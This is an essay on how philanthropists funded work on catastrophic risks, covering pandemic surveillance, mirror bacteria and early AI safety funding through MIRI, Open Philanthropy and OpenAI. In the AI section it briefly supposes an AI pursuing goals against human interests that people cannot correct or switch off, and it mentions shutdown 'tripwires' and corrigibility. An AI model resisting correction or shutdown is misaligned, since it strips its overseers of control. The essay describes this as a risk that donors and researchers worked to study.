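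Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested monitoring the field and periodically reassessing the risks. This is cheap, provokes few people and does little to advance the technology. Drexler thought informed observers would be unlikely to miss the warning signs, though Phoenix believed a secret government project could go unnoticed.

There is now more to monitor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). By comparison, Drexler's factory would have to place about 5 × 10²¹ atoms every second to make a kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds.

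## Pandemics and mirror bacteria, funded after and before the event

Donors could reasonably doubt that anyone would ever build Drexler's factories, but they knew that pandemics happen. There were outbreaks of SARS, bird flu, swine flu and Ebola between 2002 and 2014. A few foundations had funded work on outbreaks since about 2000, but several of their programmes had closed before COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019. Much more funding came after people began dying from it.

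Work on the risk from mirror bacteria, by contrast, received funding before any disaster. These microbes, which nobody has yet made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists fear a catastrophe because immune systems might fail to recognise them. In 2019, a private funder began paying for research that covered this danger. The resulting assessment came out in December 2024, when its authors thought the technology was at least a decade away.

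### Watching for outbreaks in Southeast Asia

The Rockefeller Foundation, which had fought infectious diseases since its earliest days, began funding surveillance of new ones in Southeast Asia and China in 1999. Surveillance means collecting and sharing reports of illness so that officials notice outbreaks early. Rosalia Sciortino, a former director of the foundation's Bangkok office, recalled in Alliance magazine that most of the world was then worried about HIV/AIDS or familiar diseases such as malaria. People working in the region were more concerned about the trade in wild animals, growing commercial livestock farms and settlements spreading into wild habitats, all of which gave animal viruses more chances to infect humans.

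The Bangkok programme spent about $2 million a year. Its main creation was the Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance Consortium, through which neighbouring governments worked together to control disease. SARS, a coronavirus disease, broke out in China in 2002, and bird flu followed in 2003. Sciortino thinks the consortium helped officials trust each other during both. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, with help from Google's foundation, later supported the consortium, as did the eBay billionaire Jeff Skoll's Skoll Foundation.

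The outbreaks also attracted the Asian Development Bank and the American and Australian aid agencies, which could spend much more. Ten years after SARS, the region seemed better prepared. Then aid budgets shrank, donors decided Southeast Asia was rich enough to manage alone, and health funders shifted towards chronic diseases or single infections such as malaria.

Rockefeller had expanded its own work in 2007 but ended it in 2012. Inside Philanthropy's *As the COVID Fight Continues, Who's Funding Surveillance for the Next Biological Threat?* (2021) reports that the foundation thought it had met its objectives. Sciortino blames a change of leadership and calls the ending premature. Both explanations could be true, since a new president who wants to end an old programme may be more inclined to judge it a success.

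Nobody knows how much a longer programme would have helped in 2020. Sciortino thinks well of it but helped to run it, and a network in the Mekong basin might not have noticed an outbreak in Wuhan, well to the north. But Rick Bright, who later ran a pandemic institute for Rockefeller, thought that failures of trust had made COVID-19 worse by keeping governments from sharing what they knew. The Mekong consortium had worked on that problem and had cost very little.

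### Sloan's ten years

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in New York started a programme on biosecurity, meaning protection against dangerous organisms, in 2000, a year before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. The foundation spent $44.1 million on the programme, which ended in 2010. Its grants supported a research centre in Pittsburgh, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and an influential National Academies report on how people might misuse biological research. They also paid for police training through Interpol and for Ready.gov, the American government's campaign to prepare households for emergencies.

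Sloan was not quite alone. Also in 2000, the trustees of the Carnegie Corporation approved grants to strengthen the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no means of checking whether countries were obeying it. When efforts to improve the treaty stalled, the foundation had to change direction (Carnegie Corporation, 2009).

Whether Sloan acted before mainstream recognition depends on how much recognition counts as mainstream. Bill Clinton supposedly found Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* so alarming that he ordered the government to pay more attention to biosecurity (Inside Philanthropy, *Experts Have Long Warned About a Pandemic. Why Wasn't Philanthropy Paying Attention?*). If so, one president was worried before Sloan made its first grant. But the big federal budgets came later, and in 2000 foundations faced little public pressure to take up the subject.

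Sloan counts those budgets among its successes, calculating that federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000 per cent between 2000 and 2010. The anthrax letters surely explain most of the increase, since Congress could hardly have ignored them. Sloan's grants more plausibly affected how the government used the money, because they had given some specialists time to think about the problem before officials needed advice.

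Sloan may have ended the programme for reasons largely unrelated to the remaining danger. Paula Olsiewski of Sloan told GiveWell (2013) that the foundation usually funded a subject for ten years. Sloan could also reasonably argue that the government had taken over the work, which Reich thinks should happen when a foundation's experiment succeeds.

Private funding was still very thin afterwards. GiveWell knew of only one donor with a dedicated biosecurity programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which seemed to have spent about $1.5 million on the subject in 2011. Jeff Skoll had created the fund in 2009 with $100 million for five threats. According to the Skoll Foundation's *Join us in the Journey to Transformation*, the fund closed as intended in 2017, and its pandemic work continued in a new organisation, Ending Pandemics.

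### Open Philanthropy and the emergency

GiveWell spoke to Olsiewski in July 2013, while looking into biosecurity as a possible cause. The large Ebola epidemic in West Africa had not yet begun, so it cannot explain GiveWell's interest, although it may have made the later decision to fund biosecurity easier. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's work, made its first biosecurity grants in 2015 and had committed more than $101 million by November 2021.

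Its largest grants went to the centre that Sloan had supported in Pittsburgh, by then at Johns Hopkins. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, each over three years. Together the grants equalled about four-fifths of what Sloan had spent on its entire programme, without adjusting for inflation. Sloan's early funding had therefore given a later donor an organisation that could use a large sum, which is a less visible benefit of field building.

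In March 2020, Inside Philanthropy found that hardly any other donors had thought about biosecurity, so most foundations were starting from scratch. The article suggested that nuclear weapons and climate change had fitted subjects that foundations already funded, peace and the environment, and had also attracted journalists and activists. For pandemics, the lack of public pressure seems a better explanation than a poor fit with existing subjects, since Rockefeller had been fighting diseases for a century.

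COVID-19 pushed foundations to fund pandemic work. The Skoll Foundation began a $100 million response in April 2020, concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa, and promised another $100 million over five years in September 2021. In July 2021, Rockefeller returned to global disease surveillance, nine years after closing its earlier programme. It started a Pandemic Prevention Institute with $20 million and committed up to $150 million to it. Other donors focused on speed. Fast Grants, for example, paid scientists for COVID-19 research within days. In 2022, Gates, Wellcome and the Rockefeller Foundation became the founding philanthropic donors to a World Bank fund for pandemic preparedness.

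But many foundations were already losing interest. American foundations' COVID-19 funding fell by 31 per cent in 2021, according to Devex's *US foundations decrease global COVID-19 giving despite ongoing needs*, even though the virus was still spreading across continents that autumn. The value of drug companies' deals with non-profit partners also fell, from more than $21.4 billion in 2021 to $755 million in 2024 and $127 million in 2025, according to *Pandemic-era nonprofit funding fades from biopharma in 2025* (Lanier, 2026).

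By 2023, people working to prevent the next pandemic were struggling to get attention. Jason Matheny, a former White House official who runs the research organisation RAND, told Founders Pledge that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of paying. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre described the same fatigue in government. Founders Pledge found that many traditional donors were fatigued too, and that FTX's collapse had removed millions more in funding from the field.

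### Testing the cycle of panic and neglect

Many people who work on pandemics describe a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens governments and donors into spending, but their interest fades before they finish preparing for the next one. Inside Philanthropy's *To End the "Cycle of Panic and Neglect," Funders Back a New Global Pandemic Network* applied this description to foundations as well as governments. If all philanthropy followed this cycle, each funder's spending would jump after an outbreak and fall back a few years later.

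No complete annual series exists for private biosecurity funding, but individual donors' totals allow a rough comparison over time. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives the latest total, more than $260 million in grants by the organisation. It had committed $101 million of that by late 2021, leaving about $160 million for the following four or five years.

| Donor | Period | Total | Average per year |
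|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller's Bangkok programme | From 1999 | Not known | $2 million |
| Sloan | 2000–2010 | $44.1 million | $4.4 million |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund, biosecurity only | 2011 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2015 to November 2021 | $101 million | About $15 million |
| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Late 2021 to 2026 | About $160 million | $32–40 million |

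The last row is reliable only if both totals cover the same kinds of grant, and they may not, because the earlier one excluded related scientific research. However, individual awards also suggest that spending was high. The list published by Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of this money, includes three grants totaling $15.1 million between November 2024 and January 2025, an amount that Sloan took more than three years to spend.

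These donors do not fit the cycle. Rockefeller and Sloan began before SARS and the anthrax letters, and Open Philanthropy began five years before COVID-19. Its average spending seems to have at least doubled after 2021, when other donors were losing interest. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) compiles grants connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. It also shows no obvious collapse in funding. A quick breakdown by its author suggested that AI was getting more money while other catastrophic risks were getting about the same as over the previous five years. The public records for 2025 are incomplete, and one commenter thought they might omit as much as half of Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks.

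The cycle describes aid agencies and general foundations much better. Even for them, a fall in COVID-19 giving is weak evidence of neglect, because much of the money paid for relief, tests and vaccines that people needed less as the emergency passed. Founders Pledge's interviews are more worrying because they concern preparation for the next pandemic.

Forgetfulness also cannot explain all the closures before 2020, since Sloan and Skoll ended their programmes as planned, in 2010 and 2017. Rockefeller ended its own in 2012. Each decision may have been sensible for that foundation, but nobody was responsible for checking what would remain after all three left. A field can lose much of its private support this way without anyone deciding that the danger has passed.

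Biosecurity work on the worst pandemics now relies heavily on one donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also specialises in catastrophic risks, gave about 7 per cent of its 2025 grants to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). This was probably between $2 million and $3 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that the AI company grew out of, has also funded biosecurity.

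### From a passing remark to a warning

Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each, so their proteins are left-handed and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed proteins and left-handed DNA.

Organisms often recognise each other by the shape of their molecules. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that studies the risk, compared an immune receptor to a right-handed glove that a left hand does not fit properly. The viruses and predators that kill ordinary bacteria might also have trouble recognising mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that escaped and grew could therefore infect people, animals and plants, and might be impossible to remove from the environment.

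In 1992, after another team had made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University warned in a letter to *Science* that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. They wrote that anyone making it should "consider these matters in detail before getting started" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*). A 2010 article in *Wired* made a similar point. But neither the letter nor the article described the danger in enough detail for experts to dispute it, and for years nobody else did either, partly because the technology seemed so remote.

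In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the National Science Foundation, the American research agency. One of their favourites was to make mirror bacteria, which might teach scientists about the origin of life and manufacture long-lasting drugs. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the agency then funded some early work, and that public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended the meeting, remembers that it included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

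Open Philanthropy's staff had been gathering information on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and one of them had suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity, including whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous. That same year, the American government was paying scientists to take the first steps towards making them. Esvelt's work was not expensive; one grant to his laboratory, in March 2021, was for $1 million.

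Esvelt became alarmed but was not an expert in all the relevant subjects. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, over dinner, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, and neither could the immunologists and ecologists he consulted. He later worked with the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and others, including Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the original government grants to explore mirror life. From late 2023 they asked a widening group of experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

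On 12 December 2024 the group, several of whose members had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. According to a summary by the JCVI, Glass's institute, they concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Publication came about five years after Esvelt's first funding and under three years after the dinner. It came 32 years after the letter from Purdue, so the idea had long been available to anyone who wanted to pursue it. If the 2024 report counts as the first well-argued public warning, the first grant preceded it, which has not happened with any of the other risks so far. That makes the donors look slightly better than they deserve, because they kept the concern private for several years while the scientists checked it.

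Open Philanthropy's grant probably brought the warning forward by some years. Specialists in several fields had failed to connect what they knew, and Relman found that everyone he approached was unfamiliar with some part of the argument. Someone might still have done this work without the grant. Esvelt had worried about self-spreading genetic technologies since at least 2016, and could have identified the danger of mirror bacteria by himself.

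Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the assessment, according to the *Technical report on mirror bacteria*. It then supported Smith's fund, along with the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and Patrick Collison, a payments entrepreneur who had helped start Fast Grants. Sloan's 2024 grant paid for a series of discussions led by scientists, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*. With that grant, the foundation returned to a biological danger fourteen years after closing its biosecurity programme.

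Publicity risked giving a terrorist an idea. Smith said in 2025 that malicious people now worried him more than scientists did. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* nevertheless argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify an early warning, even with much still uncertain. To avoid surprising anyone, the scientists had also briefed the White House, the American research agencies, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore before publishing.

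### Agreement and dissent, 2025 to 2026

Scientists had asked research funders to promise not to support the creation of mirror life, the American Association of Immunologists told its members (AAI, 2025). Sloan and some other large science funders have since announced that they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. This use of philanthropic influence is unusual because it costs nothing and requires no grantee, but it can slow only scientists who need those foundations' money.

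Official bodies responded quickly too, though their recommendations do not bind laboratories. A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Smith reported that British officials thought governments should prevent the creation of such cells and that a German expert committee had endorsed the risk analysis. In March 2026, the scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General published a brief on the danger.

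Smith's fund organised much of the discussion. It planned conferences for 2025 and 2026 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*. Nautilus' *What to know about mirror life* reported that scientists met in Manchester. The Russian-language site kz24.news reported that the Singapore meeting took place on 28 September 2026, two months after RAND researchers proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from making mirror life. The American National Academies also held a workshop in September 2025 at the fund's request, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

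Glass has said that almost everyone agrees creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, added that preventing it was proving harder than one might expect. Prevention is difficult because useful and dangerous research share many of the same steps. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala would stop the research before anyone builds a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop the mirror version because it could produce such drugs more efficiently.

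Zhu also thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Other critics doubt the danger itself. Some point out that immune systems already recognise certain sugars in both left- and right-handed forms. According to kz24.news, British scientific advisers observed that a mirror structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted people to keep studying it.

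The critics have a fair point that the danger is inferred from ordinary biology and from people with immune disorders, since nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously challenged the main argument and that no economic benefit could justify the risk. A ban on building a complete organism seems sensible even to someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, because almost nobody has a good reason to build one. The case for stopping research on mirror molecules is much weaker, and scientists who accept the worst-case scenario still disagree about where research should stop.

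### Why early action was easier here

Scientists gave up mirror bacteria readily, probably mainly because they had so little to lose. No laboratory or army had an existing organism to defend. Most synthetic biologists who work on the subject expect the first one in 10 to 30 years, although the Harvard geneticist George Church thinks it could happen within a couple of years. Smith cited estimates that creating one would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so a small group could not do it unnoticed on an ordinary research grant.

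Few people were trying to make mirror life, so it was possible to talk to most of them. Smith said in 2025 that everyone who had announced that they wanted to make it had joined the discussion and now opposed making it. Persuading a few dozen biologists is very different from persuading the Soviet and American governments, which already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

There was also no industry to object. Smith saw little commercial reason to make a whole mirror organism. Disagreement begins with mirror-image drugs, which do have commercial value. A similar disagreement arose over nanotechnology, where Drexler's warnings seemed to threaten many chemists' existing research budgets.

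The way the scientists delivered the warning also helped. Drexler had gone to the public first and antagonised the chemists he needed to convince. Relman and his colleagues spent almost three years consulting specialists in private, then published the technical report on the same day as the article. The public heard about the danger from people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves and were hard to dismiss as outsiders.

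Finally, Esvelt did not have to look for a foundation that covered the subject, because his donor's staff already had it on their own list. It was there because Open Philanthropy had chosen biosecurity in 2015 and hired people to think about unlikely catastrophes. Carnegie similarly had experts on Soviet missiles available when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Open Philanthropy's influence is also a reason for some caution. It helped pay for the original research, the assessment and the fund that organised the conferences and requested the National Academies' workshop. James Wagstaff, a structural biologist on its staff, went with Relman to convince Glass early in 2024. A funder that employs people to find catastrophic risks will tend to believe it has found one. The scientists who abandoned their own projects and the reviews by governments and UNESCO provide some reassurance. But in 2025 Smith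 thought only about ten people worldwide were working full-time on the problem, and most of the money for independent critics would have to come from other sources.

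## AI risk to 2022, two decades with few donors

Open Philanthropy began paying for research on mirror bacteria in 2019, when hardly anyone had argued that they were dangerous. It was much slower to act on artificial intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the organisation, first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, but Open Philanthropy did not make AI risk a priority until 2016.

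An AI system that outperformed people at almost every mental task might do them enormous harm if it pursued goals that conflicted with human interests and people could not correct it or switch it off. Researchers call the problem of giving AI the right goals "alignment". Until 2014, a few rich people and some smaller donors paid for nearly all alignment work, which probably never cost more than about $2 million a year.

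### An institute with a few large donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Its original aim was to speed up the creation of human-level AI, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, but in 2005 its staff realised that such an AI might wipe out humanity and turned to the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford the same year.

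The Singularity Institute was tiny, with about $32,450 in the bank at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of its tax filings. Its income began to grow in 2006, when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match $100,000 of other people's gifts. In 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The analyst had expected many small donors and was surprised by how much the institute relied on a few big ones.

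That was still true in February 2011, when staff told Karnofsky (2011) that the institute took in $500,000 to $700,000 a year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts Thiel's total support at more than $1.6 million. The *Timeline of AI safety* finds no sign of gifts from Thiel to the field after 2015.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, became another important donor. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), he told Karnofsky that he valued the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, as a place to spread these ideas. He also wanted more research on practical safeguards such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet.

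### Karnofsky's case against giving

Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, which he had co-founded in 2007, and readers kept asking him about the institute. He first answered in June 2010, writing that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor (GiveWell, 2010). In May 2012 he explained his reasons at length on LessWrong, a discussion site the institute had started.

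Karnofsky objected to the institute's plan itself, which was to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI so that the first very powerful system would have a utility function in harmony with human wishes. A utility function scores every outcome, and the system acts to get the highest score it can. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the theory and found no mistake, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because the world's safety would depend on a complicated theory that the designers had never tested by experiment.

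He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such software a "tool". Tools and "agents" both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, but a tool reports the action and the reasoning behind it, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action and still get the advice. Almost all existing software was a tool in this sense, yet the institute seemed to assume without argument that advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it.

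The institute's scenario also seemed too specific to him, because it depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine that was better than people at everything. He thought the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI had a more than 90 per cent chance of proving meaningless or unimportant.

The rest of his post criticised the organisation. It had few endorsements from relevant experts, and even Thiel did not seem to share its specific views. It published little and avoided goals that it could clearly fail to meet. Its staff appeared to think they were unusually rational, but had no achievements to prove it. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

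Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He and the institute's leading figures rejected this argument. But he called reducing extinction risks a promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that would let them choose recipients later.

Luke Muehlhauser, who later studied the growth of young fields for Open Philanthropy, was the institute's executive director. He accepted most of the complaints about its management. In the replies to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said several people now checked the bank accounts regularly. When he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

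Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the institute himself, and that it had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it. That is a good argument against Karnofsky's advice to withhold money. If donors had stopped giving a few years earlier, the institute might have closed before anyone could reform it.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Most importantly, he changed how he interpreted the silence of experts. He had assumed that any subject this important must have recognised experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish.

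In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues were uninterested in the question or afraid that discussing it would make them seem unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. GiveWell started a brief investigation in January 2014, and by June he suspected that the lack of activity was an oversight.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was so close to the institute's, though more carefully stated. Instead it won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that the alignment problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools and agents, so it was unlikely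 to be why they had ignored the subject.

In early 2015, a conference organised by the new Future of Life Institute confirmed his impression that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He now believed that no academic field covered the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly given them more thought than Bostrom and the Singularity Institute's staff.

Technical progress mattered too. Growing excitement about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, made agents look easier to build than tools. Researchers also found it very difficult to see how the new neural networks reached their conclusions, so a tool might not be able to explain its advice.

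Karnofsky then worried instead that AI risk had become too popular to need his support. Open Philanthropy contributed to a round of research grants by the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and commissioned a survey of the field. It decided there was still plenty to fund, and made AI a high priority in 2016.

Karnofsky did not think he had been stubborn or illogical, and said new observations had gradually changed his mind. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, but he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence. People are poor judges of such influences on themselves, though Karnofsky published enough of his earlier reasoning for others to check.

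### Which objections held up

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were largely right, as Muehlhauser acknowledged. His preference for experiment over pure theory also matches how companies came to build AI. They train systems on data, test them and try to correct what goes wrong, rather than writing down a formula for human values. Campos and Schiff describe how influence shifted from about 2015 towards people who expected gradual progress and thought they could learn from existing systems, and Karnofsky was among the most prominent of them.

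Karnofsky's argument about tools has held up less well. He identified a real difference between tools and agents, but he did not show that people would be content with the safer design. A system administrator who replied to his 2012 post pointed out that people who automate routine work start with a program that answers questions, then let it act on its own once it seems reliable, because checking every step is tedious. AI companies have since moved from chatbots to agents in much the same way.

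He was half right about Friendly AI. Few people use the term now, and the theory the institute hoped to complete has had little influence on how companies train their systems. But a whole field now studies the problem the theory was meant to solve, and it still uses some of the institute's vocabulary, such as "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

Karnofsky's biggest mistake was drawing a conclusion from the experts' silence. The mistake was understandable, since chemists had ignored Drexler partly because they had serious doubts about assemblers. But a funder can't tell from silence alone whether experts have rejected an idea or never considered it. Karnofsky found out by asking them, which he could have done several years earlier at almost no cost.

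Karnofsky's criticisms of the Singularity Institute were also a poor reason to fund nobody. Bostrom's group at Oxford was studying the same danger, and wrote the book that eventually helped to persuade him. According to Campos and Schiff, the book drew heavily on ideas from the institute's circle, so the donors who had funded the institute despite Karnofsky's doubts had probably helped to change his mind.

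Karnofsky's scepticism may not have delayed a large AI programme by much, because AI was among the first subjects that Open Philanthropy chose after its slow search for causes. If he had been convinced in 2012, he could have made some small grants sooner.

### From $2 million a year to $40 million

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others. This was nearly six times what the AI safety field had spent in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Most of the field's money in 2014 had gone to Bostrom's group and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Civic Intelligence has compiled MIRI's accounts from its tax filings.

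| Year | MIRI's income | MIRI's spending | Spending by the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91 million | $0.64 million | Not known |
| 2011 | $0.95 million | $0.96 million | Not known |
| 2012 | $1.63 million | $1.31 million | Not known |
| 2013 | $1.72 million | $0.70 million | Not known |
| 2014 | $1.13 million | $0.95 million | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $1.66 million | $1.65 million | $3.28 million |
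| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $6.56 million |
| 2017 | $5.94 million | $2.12 million | $10.5 million (forecast) |

The last column counts work explicitly aimed at reducing the risk from superintelligent machines, including rough guesses for companies, but leaves out research on reliable software that might turn out to help. Grants are counted when recipients spend them, so Musk's gift had little effect on the 2015 figure. AI Impacts assumed that its recipients spent nothing that year and only 37 per cent of their grants in 2016.

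Open Philanthropy soon became the main donor. By October 2016 it had given about $7.5 million, including $5.5 million for a new centre led by Russell at Berkeley, according to a press report reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Campos and Schiff put its total at $330 million by 2023, an average of roughly $40 million a year, which is probably more than everyone had spent on the subject between 2000 and 2014. The charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists as a whole spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

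As of 2024, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy, about nine times what Thiel had given, and $1.1 million from Tallinn.

The funding lag depends on which warning counts as the first well-argued one. A reasonable choice is Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote in 2005 and published in 2008. Counting from that chapter, the lag was seven to ten years for Musk's gift and eight to eleven for Open Philanthropy's programme, about half as long as the wait for Ford's arms control centres.

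The Obama administration took some interest in AI in 2016, but heads of government did not treat extreme risks from AI as a serious subject until 2023. Large, lasting funding began about seven years before that, so in this case philanthropists did not wait for mainstream recognition. But Musk and Open Philanthropy both acted after a widely praised book had made the subject easier to take seriously. Donors who funded work on AI risk earlier, when most people thought the subject silly, gave much less.

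### What the money bought

The early donors mainly funded people to develop ideas. MIRI and Bostrom's group wrote most of the influential early work on AI risk, and Yudkowsky's essays helped attract a community of readers who later became researchers, donors and founders. The Singularity Summit brought many of these people together, and by 2010 it was making a profit.

After 2015, donors paid for organisations and training. In 2014 almost all the work took place at two institutes, but by 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, many of them small university projects funded by Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships, conferences, courses and academic centres. It often had to choose people without relevant degrees or a track record, because no university taught the subject.

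The field also formed close ties with the companies building AI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described risks from AI as problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could study. Each led the safety team at OpenAI for a time. Amodei then left to start Anthropic, a competing AI company, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose offshoot tests companies' systems for dangerous abilities.

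Companies, not donors, paid for about a quarter of the field's work in 2016, and several researchers moved from non-profits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI Impacts noted that such moves made total spending rise faster than output, because the same people earned much higher salaries after moving.

### Little advocacy and policy work

The money did much less to prepare the public or governments. In 2016, spending on AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should handle the technology, grew by about 20 per cent, while spending across the whole field doubled. AI Impacts suggested that donors knew how to find and train technical researchers but had no comparable route for policy experts. It also found that organisations did little work aimed at the public because they were afraid of presenting the subject badly.

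Open Philanthropy's grants show the same priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists a total of $626,000 in general support from 2017 to 2020 for that institute, which had organised a well-known open letter on AI. OpenAI received almost fifty times as much. The main exception was a $55 million grant in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government.

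Caution made sense at first because chemists had reacted badly to Drexler's publicity. AI researchers, by contrast, gradually became willing to discuss safety. But caution also left the field with few people who knew how to talk to legislators. Most AI donors did nothing on the scale of Carnegie's effort to introduce arms control experts to senators. Campos and Schiff report that when public interest surged after 2022, only a few experts were available to meet the demand from policymakers, and donors rapidly increased their grants for policy work.

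### Did the donors speed up AI?

Some people who worry about AI think that safety donors made the danger worse. The Singularity Institute began as an attempt to build advanced AI, and later paid for some of researcher Ben Goertzel's work on it. Yudkowsky also introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of DeepMind, to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Google later bought DeepMind, which became one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

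DeepMind's success then encouraged competition. In 2015 Musk, Sam Altman, Thiel and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. They promised $1 billion, which Campos and Schiff describe as donated, but OpenAI received only part of it. Within a year of giving $10 million for safety research, Musk had joined a group that promised a hundred times as much to build the technology.

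The most disputed grant came in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a gift of $30 million over three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than any safety organisation if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and wanted to be close enough to affect OpenAI's decisions. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

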